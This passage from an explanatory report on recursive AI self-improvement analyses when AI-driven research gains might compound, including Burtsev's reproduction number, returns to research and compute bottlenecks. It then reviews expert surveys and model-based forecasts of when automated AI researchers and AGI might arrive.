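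The age of the basic idea is a weaker argument. Traditional evolutionary programs change code largely at random, whereas a language model can read the code and the error messages and suggest a change for a reason. That is probably why one general method now works on kernels, scaffolds and training data, and why AIDE²'s changes also helped with weather forecasting. MetaRSI's updated improver is direct but limited evidence of something beyond ordinary feedback. Bentley's standard is also full RSI, but a laboratory could speed up its research considerably while people still chose the problems and ran the factories. A planner would need to know about that speedup long before an AI met Bentley's standard.

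The minimum abilities in the following table are estimates based on the systems that worked. Only STOP comes close to finding a minimum, because it also tested models that failed.

| Method | Minimum ability to start | Evaluator | Demonstrated result | Better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based rewriting | Theorem proving, plus accurate axioms about itself and its environment | A proof that the rewrite raises expected utility | None on a modern AI system | Yes in theory |
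| Rewriting the scaffold | Coding at about GPT-4's level for a simple loop | Benchmarks or hidden test data | Darwin Gödel Machine: 20% to 50% on SWE-bench; AIDE²: matched or beat a staff-built agent on four outside benchmarks | Mixed for STOP, inconclusive for AIDE² |
| Training on self-generated data | None for board games; a small language model for SEAL | Game results, known answers or AI judges | Superhuman play; SEAL: 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about a passage | Narrowly for SEAL; MetaRSI's updated improver gained 7.2 points against 4.9 |
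| Searching for algorithms and chip code | Writing plausible edits to code | Automatic checks of correctness and speed | AlphaEvolve: 1% off Gemini's training time | Not shown |
| Research that produces a successor | Near-expert AI research, including judgement about what to try | Experiments, some of them slow and expensive | Slight gains for A-Evolve-Training; Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research under supervision | Not shown |
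| Improving the hardware supply chain | Narrow design skill for circuits; broad physical ability for factories | Software checks for circuits; real production for factories | Better circuits in production chips | Not shown |

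## Working out when improvement begins to compound

AlphaEvolve used AI to improve AI when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but that did not guarantee a second improvement. One gain is enough to start a feedback loop, but sustaining it takes a long series of gains, each of which must help researchers find the next by more than enough to offset the easy ideas running out. Most technologies with a feedback loop never get that far. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips run better chip-design software. Yet keeping chips improving at their usual pace has taken more and more labour, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026).

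### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose that a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 80 hours' worth of it ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours. It is only about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work k times, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Someone still has to do the remaining 20 hours however large k becomes, so the speedup can't exceed 5 while s is 0.8. Past a certain point, being able to do more of the work helps more than doing it faster. Raising k from 10 to 100 increases the speedup from 3.6 to 4.8, while leaving k at 10 and raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it to 5.3.

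Doubling research labour also usually less than doubles the rate of discovery, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. If the rate of progress grows as the square root of research labour (an illustrative assumption), 3.6 times the labour gives only about 1.9 times the rate of progress. The pace then stays at that level unless the faster research produces AI that raises s or k again.

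The formula is strict because it assumes that no research task can substitute for another. But a company might run fifty cheap AI analyses and need less of a senior researcher's judgement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for this with a number that is 0 when no substitution is possible and rises as substitution becomes easier. At the paper's central value of 0.61, the ceiling for an AI that can do 80% of the work is about 62 times the human pace, instead of 5 times. At 0.83, the highest value considered, it is over 10,000 times. The central value comes from a general model of AI automation, so these figures mostly show how uncertain the ceiling is.

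### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar number for AI research.

Suppose that an AI becomes slightly more capable. Research speeds up because the AI is now more useful to it. Research also slows down, because nobody can make the same improvement twice and the next one is harder to find. Burtsev describes the balance with three quantities:

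- *a* is the strength of the feedback: how much one more unit of capability would raise later research productivity if all of the benefit got through.
- *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development pipeline, including review, testing, training and deployment.
- *σ* (sigma) is how much harder one more unit of capability makes further progress.

The extra unit raises the pace of research by χa and lowers it by σ. Research ends up faster if χa is greater than σ, which is the same as saying that

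R = χa / σ

is greater than 1. RSI is then self-amplifying. For example, suppose that an extra point of capability would make research 10% more productive, that 60% of the benefit survives, and that each point makes the next 4% harder. R is then 0.6 × 10 / 4, or 1.5.

None of these quantities is a level of intelligence, so two companies using the same AI could have different values of R if one of them takes months to review the AI's proposals and discards most of them. If only 30% of the benefit survived in the example, R would be 0.75. The difficulty of further progress also depends on what researchers have already found, so a new type of network that led to many new ideas could push R above 1 even if the AI doing the research stayed the same. R can also fall as AI gets better. In one of Burtsev's simulations, it rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before the AI reaches the level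 that Burtsev labels AGI.

Fast progress, such as a steep rise in benchmark scores, doesn't prove that R is above 1. A company that doubles its budget makes discoveries faster, but it also uses up the easy ones faster. In Burtsev's equations these two effects cancel out and R stays the same. A loop with R just above 1 may also amplify gains so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. To tell the difference, someone would have to follow several development cycles and estimate how much each gain contributes to the next.

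Laboratories also pick up improvements from each other's papers, software and former employees. Suppose a one-unit gain at either of two laboratories leads to a later gain of 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other, after allowing for rising difficulty. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both gain one unit, each then gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, for a total of 1.1, so together their gains compound. (For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue.) A company's report that its own loop is below 1 could therefore be true even when the industry's is above 1.

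### A value of 1.5 and a half-year cycle

R says whether a gain grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long it takes to come back as better research. Burtsev's main simulations use half a year. If R is 1.5 and research is otherwise extremely fast, a company with one extra point of capability has an extra 1.5 points half a year later, 2.25 after a year and about 5 after two years. As a continuous growth rate, this is

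ln(1.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.81 per year

Extra staff or money cannot raise the rate above this limit unless R rises or the cycle gets shorter. With a three-month cycle, the extra gain could grow fivefold in a year instead of 2.25-fold.

At ordinary research speeds it grows much more slowly. Solving Burtsev's equation with the figures from the example (each point makes the next 4% harder, and R is 1.5) gives these results:

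| Overall progress | Yearly growth of an extra gain |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 22% |
| 28 points a year | 37% |
| 140 points a year | 83% |
| No limit | 125% |

The example's fourteen points a year is close to the recent trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a planner watching the index might need years to notice that a loop like this had become self-amplifying. The example's other figures are invented. Burtsev acknowledges that there are no direct estimates yet of the feedback strength or the rate of hardening, and chose values to show how different kinds of loop would behave.

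### Returns to research

Economists have a related condition that existing data can at least partly test. It starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given chip can do, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and δ is a constant. If L is a fixed number of people, the growth rate of A falls over time.

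If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of AI researchers that the company's chips can run, which doubles whenever efficiency doubles. Replacing L with a multiple of A turns the right-hand side into a constant times A^(1+λ−β), so the growth rate of A rises over time if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the supply of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time.

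In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this reasoning to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper.

Whether r is above or below 1 makes little difference at first. Suppose that λ is 0.5, the square-root assumption again, and that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a year. If β is 0.4, r is 1.25 and the second doubling takes 11.2 months. If β is 0.6, r is 0.83 and the second doubling takes 12.9 months. Few observers could tell these apart. But ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take 7.5 years in the first case and 13.9 years in the second.

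Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and research staff growth at about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho; and Ho and Parker Whitfill.

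| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

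Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. The inputs are just as uncertain. Published estimates of yearly efficiency growth in language models include threefold for the main stage of training and 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, r is 1 when efficiency also triples and 2.1 when it grows tenfold.

Davidson still considers a large effect likely. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, he estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Both estimates assume that AI research has been fully automated, and don't address when or whether that will happen.

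### A second condition

An r above 1 implies more AI researchers, but not necessarily better ones, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. Tadepalli raises the same objection, arguing that if enough weak researchers could always match one strong one, then, implausibly, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

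Tadepalli therefore adds a condition for capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Unless this share grows, the remaining human work limits how much efficiency gains can speed up research, as it did in the 100-hour project. Efficiency must also improve, because as the share grows, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

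To estimate capability growth, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's suite. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22), compared with 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on which ranges one considers plausible.

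Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Measuring efficiency more accurately would therefore help forecasters more than improving any other figure in the calculation. The finding that capability is improving fast enough is weaker than it looks, because it relies on METR's tasks, which are mostly checkable. If some research tasks are hard to automate because they need judgement, they won't be automated at the rate Tadepalli assumes as the time horizon lengthens.

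### How strong the loop is now

The condition r > 1 describes a company whose research AI has taken over entirely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look at the mixed teams of people and AI that exist today. Acceleration sustains itself, on their account, if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

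Each "response" is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If research effort rises by 1% for every 1% gain in efficiency, the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Like Burtsev's number, the product compares feedback with rising difficulty, and Burtsev notes the resemblance. Burtsev's number also includes the length of the development cycle, but the version by Cunningham and colleagues is easier to connect to existing data.

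They take the return to research to be about 1, since both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Making AI 2.7 times as efficient (a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm) has added about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain an acceleration, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

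The actual return seems to have been about 9% per index point, which puts the whole product at roughly 0.6. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive by the end of a 16-point rise in the index, which began when AI had little measurable benefit. A return of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

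That is fairly good evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining on average over those 16 points. It is weaker evidence about the latest models, because the effect of each point is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them list several bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

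### Whether scarce computing power would stop a software-only loop

Computing power is the bottleneck researchers argue about most. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a loop in which AI improves only software from loops in which it also improves chip technology or the whole chain of production. Software can change in days, while new chip factories take years, so a sudden acceleration would have to come mainly from better software running on roughly the existing chips.

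People who doubt this would work point out that researchers have to test their ideas. If a company replaces a thousand researchers with a million AI copies but has the same chips for experiments, most of the copies will be waiting to run theirs. Some ideas also fail only at full scale, which better planning can't reveal in advance. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue that if labour is a poor substitute for computing power, an explosion would require past discoveries to make new ones easier so quickly that human researchers could have set it off without AI. They find this fairly implausible.

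They tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by shifting heavily towards computing, then computing is probably a good substitute for researchers. The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of computing to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing. An elasticity above 1 means the two are substitutes, and one near 0 means they are useful only in combination.

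Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, or how easily one can replace the other. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which makes a software-only explosion look possible. They got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead counted experiments close to the size of the leading models. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. On this second estimate, a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

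Neither figure deserves much confidence. There are only 27 data points, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was a third of training computing at every company in every year. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they admit that the assumption could make the second figure badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 was used outside final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but this estimate is hard to reconcile with the assumed ratio of one third.

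The best evidence that computing power matters comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length. Progress in training algorithms has been faster at large scale, at about 2.5-fold a year, than at small scale, at about 1.5-fold. Some of what looks like better software therefore helps only when there is more hardware to run it on. In an extreme case, capability might be

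min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a reason why the past may mislead. Researchers expected their computing budgets to grow, so they looked for algorithms that would work well at large scale. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for different ones and found them.

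People who think a software-only loop could continue argue that better researchers learn more from each experiment. They choose more informative tests, catch bugs before a run starts, and try ideas on small models first. If results from experiments a thousandth the size of a leading model carry over to full scale, a company can run a thousand times as many. The strongest recent evidence is *TasteVal*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of its experimental computing than the best human attempts did. Sceptics doubt that skill can substitute for computing in this way, and eight research tasks can't show whether the savings would hold at the scale of a leading model.

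Another argument is that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can train twice as many. Whitfill and Wu reply that the company will use the same gains to improve its leading model. If experiments must be nearly as large as that model to be informative, the company can run no more of them than before. The dispute therefore largely depends on whether AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. If it only matches people at this, the limit on full-size experiments remains.

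Scarce computing power would probably weaken a software-only loop, but nobody has shown that it would push the loop below 1. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so its 49% is likely to be too high if the sceptics are right. The supply of chips can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. It is slower than the software loop, and shortages of power or capital, or local opposition to data centres, could hold it back.

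### How long compounding could last

The self-improvement loops that are easiest to start may also run out soonest. If a kernel already runs at half of its maximum possible speed, no AI can make it more than twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that quickly picks all the apples within its reach, then has little to do until someone builds a taller robot. AI that is good at a few kinds of optimisation could similarly produce a spurt of progress that ends when most of the cost comes from parts of the system it can't improve.

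Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a disagreement about how many easy improvements remain. Pessimists point out that cutting a model's error rate from 10% to 1%, and then from 1% to 0.1%, can take ten times as much computing at each step. Optimists reply that many easy efficiency gains remain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that individual laboratories achieve roughly a fourfold gain each year with human-led research.

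When r is above 1, the equations in this field imply that efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone working on them expects this to happen, and explains that it would require improvement cycles to keep getting shorter without limit. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …) never add up to more than four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. If no cycle could take less than a month, only finitely many would fit, and computers would never become infinitely fast.

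Ord thinks the cycle very likely has a minimum length, because training a model or building a chip always takes some time. Growth could then speed up while AI shortens the cycle, continue at a steady but much higher rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and level off as improvements run out. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth to level off into an S-curve eventually, and say that nobody knows at what point. For a planner, the height of the plateau could matter more than whether growth was briefly faster than exponential, because a loop that stops after a thousandfold gain in efficiency would still have changed a great deal.

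### Why human-level ability isn't enough

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent one even if AI did all the research. Suppose AI only just reaches human level, and a company replaces every researcher with an AI of the same ability, speed and cost. Its research would continue at the same pace, and ideas would keep getting harder to find.

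Planned Obsolescence predicts that once AI contributes more to AI research than people do, there will effectively be millions of researchers instead of thousands, which would massively accelerate progress. On the square-root assumption, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 32 times as fast, if the company had enough computing power for all the researchers' experiments. This speedup could still be a single jump, because with r at 0.83, each later doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before. But the same post suggests that the first AI able to continue research without people might take years to advance it even slightly.

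Compounding could also begin before AI reaches human level. The 15% threshold isn't defined by what AI can do alone, so a model that made human researchers productive enough could meet it. In Tadepalli's equations, AI never learns to do every research task, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Of the two, only the research abilities appear in their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in efficiency. AI could therefore improve quickly at writing kernels and choosing experiments, but slowly at work where success is harder to check.

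## Turning a milestone into a date

Since AI may improve at research much faster than at other work, a forecast for one is a poor guide to the other. Even two descriptions of nearly the same ability can get very different forecasts from the same profession. The best-known example comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, in which 2,778 AI researchers answered questions in October 2023.

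### Every task or every occupation

The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The two should arrive close together, since HLMI covers every task and full automation of labour covers every occupation.

The surrounding questions might explain the 69-year gap, which slow adoption can't. Grace and colleagues asked about several particular occupations before asking about full automation, so people probably had hard cases in mind when they reached that question. They also told people to assume, for HLMI only, that science would continue without major disruption. That must bring the HLMI date forward a little, but it would make much difference only for someone with a very bleak view of the coming decades. People also had little reason to notice the conflict because, according to AI Impacts' *2022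 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant in these surveys receives a random subset of the questions.

Statistical choices also affect the dates. Survey participants give pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. A curve that fits someone's estimates for the next few decades can take many shapes after that, so the 2116 date is probably more sensitive to these choices than the 2047 one. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is a lot for a planner but far less than the 69 years between the two dates.

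AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new medians as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. The gap is still 56 years, and AI Impacts still doesn't know why it is so large. About 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled.

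The same survey contains another odd pair of dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. That is 12 years after machines were expected to outdo people at every task. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, but it is hard to believe that many respondents took both dates from one picture of the future. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

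### Forecasts with more exact targets

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its definition of AGI is more specific than "every task". The system must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

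Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Someone who held both median views would therefore give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which happens between 2050, where experts put it at 50%, and 2065, where they put it at 75%. Panellists were also predicting what other panellists would agree to, which differs slightly from predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report because of an error involving this kind of framing, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

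The panel's short-term forecasts already look too low. In April and May 2026, its median forecasts were that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete tasks of between three and four hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. If the current 50% horizon is about 40 hours and success falls with task length as in the earlier worked example, the 80% horizon is already around eight hours.

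Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. The exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. The results are a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though perhaps not by decades. Most of Todd's examples are benchmark scores and revenue, which can rise for years before AI masters 90% of the work in *every* office occupation. Forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

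Shane Legg's target is much easier. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI needn't beat a very good tax lawyer at tax law, so Legg and the median expert could agree about the pace of AI and still give dates decades apart. (They probably don't agree about the pace either.)

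The same group of people can also give different forecasts depending on how a milestone is worded. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report surveys of Anthropic's staff and of US adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only a little over half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The second milestone requires competence across a whole job rather than a single brilliant result. The public was far more doubtful about both: 39% of US adults expected the discovery, and 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do 80% of their work. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities that the milestones will be reached.

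OpenAI's target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company said it was making strong progress toward this after announcing that it had met its goal of an automated research intern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. It doesn't specify how much less, so two people could look at the same system in March 2028 and disagree about whether OpenAI had succeeded. Still, this target is more relevant to self-improvement than the other three because it concerns AI research.

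### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its forecasting model links several milestones in a chain:

1. With an Automated Coder, the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
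3. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. Superintelligence is much better than the best people at virtually all of them.

The model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The AI Futures Project has three ways to estimate how much of it an Automated Coder needs. The original extrapolates time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters give most weight to the third, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

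A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus one) at five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's employee surveys imply a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. Employees may overestimate their own speedup, but a constant exaggeration would affect the starting point more than the doubling time.

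After the first milestone, how soon the later ones follow depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better AI chooses better experiments, so effective compute grows faster and the next milestone comes sooner. In August, the forecasters added the time it takes to train a new AI model, which made very fast sequences less likely. They also adjust the results by hand. Eli Lifland shortens the later stages because the forecasting model leaves out AI's effect on chip production. Brendan Halstead sees a 25% chance that unknown delays keep the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI above six months.

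The forecast date depends far more on some inputs than on others. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. This removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he then used. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings the date forward by 15 months if ten doublings remain. The date depends most on whether successive doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for relying so heavily on this input, since changing that one number could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to understand and check but not necessarily more accurate.

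The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 by January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It then moved earlier again, with the largest jump coming after a METR report of 5 November 2026. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for the report, and they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the estimate from benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

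METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. A pace of 1.9 would then be about 1.7 from AI alone (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They tried several methods for the first of these:

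| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only explosion | During 2027 |
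| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods rely on the same recent data from one company, and some of those data are uncertain. METR's range for the overall speedup is 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between 1.24 and 2.6 on the calculation above. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

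thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

An earlier dispute concerned how closely reality was following *AI 2027*. In April, the forecasters put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the estimated speedup from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario, and by November they considered the speedup to be five months ahead of it. Either the speedup changed very quickly in those seven months or the estimates are poor, and in both cases a planner shouldn't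 rely heavily on the latest one.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

A planner can make a much simpler forecast from two numbers, the current time horizon and its doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

METR measured a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 27 months if it doubles every seven. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, which would take about 30 months at the faster rate and 52 at the slower.

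The seven-month doubling time is METR's original estimate from 2025. It suggested that AI would manage month-long tasks by about 2030, according to Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025). In more recent measurements, the time horizon is about 40 hours, or one working week, for models including GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. Although METR published the measurement in November, a projection should start from Astra's release in early September 2026.

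| Starting point | Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 30 months (August 2028) |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months (April 2027) | 20 months (May 2028) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 4 months | 8 months (May 2027) | 23 months (August 2028) |
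| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | 14 months (November 2027) | 40 months (January 2030) |

With a four-month doubling time, both starting points give the same dates, because the horizon grew at almost exactly that rate between them. With a seven-month doubling time, the later starting point gives dates five or six months earlier. METR has trouble measuring horizons this long, and if the true figure were 20 hours instead of 40, every date in the last three rows would be one doubling time later.

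The trend could speed up or slow down. If the first doubling from 40 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the trend reaches a working year after about 18 months, instead of 23 at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 10% longer, it gets there after about 29 months. A few more measurements would hardly distinguish these cases, since the second doubling would take 3.6 months in one and 4.4 in the other.

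The doubling time might get shorter because AI is speeding up the research behind the trend. It might also shorten once tasks are very long, since someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. However, Megan Kinniment of METR has pointed out that the trend depends on continued improvements in hardware and software and on enough training data. A shortage of any of these could slow it.

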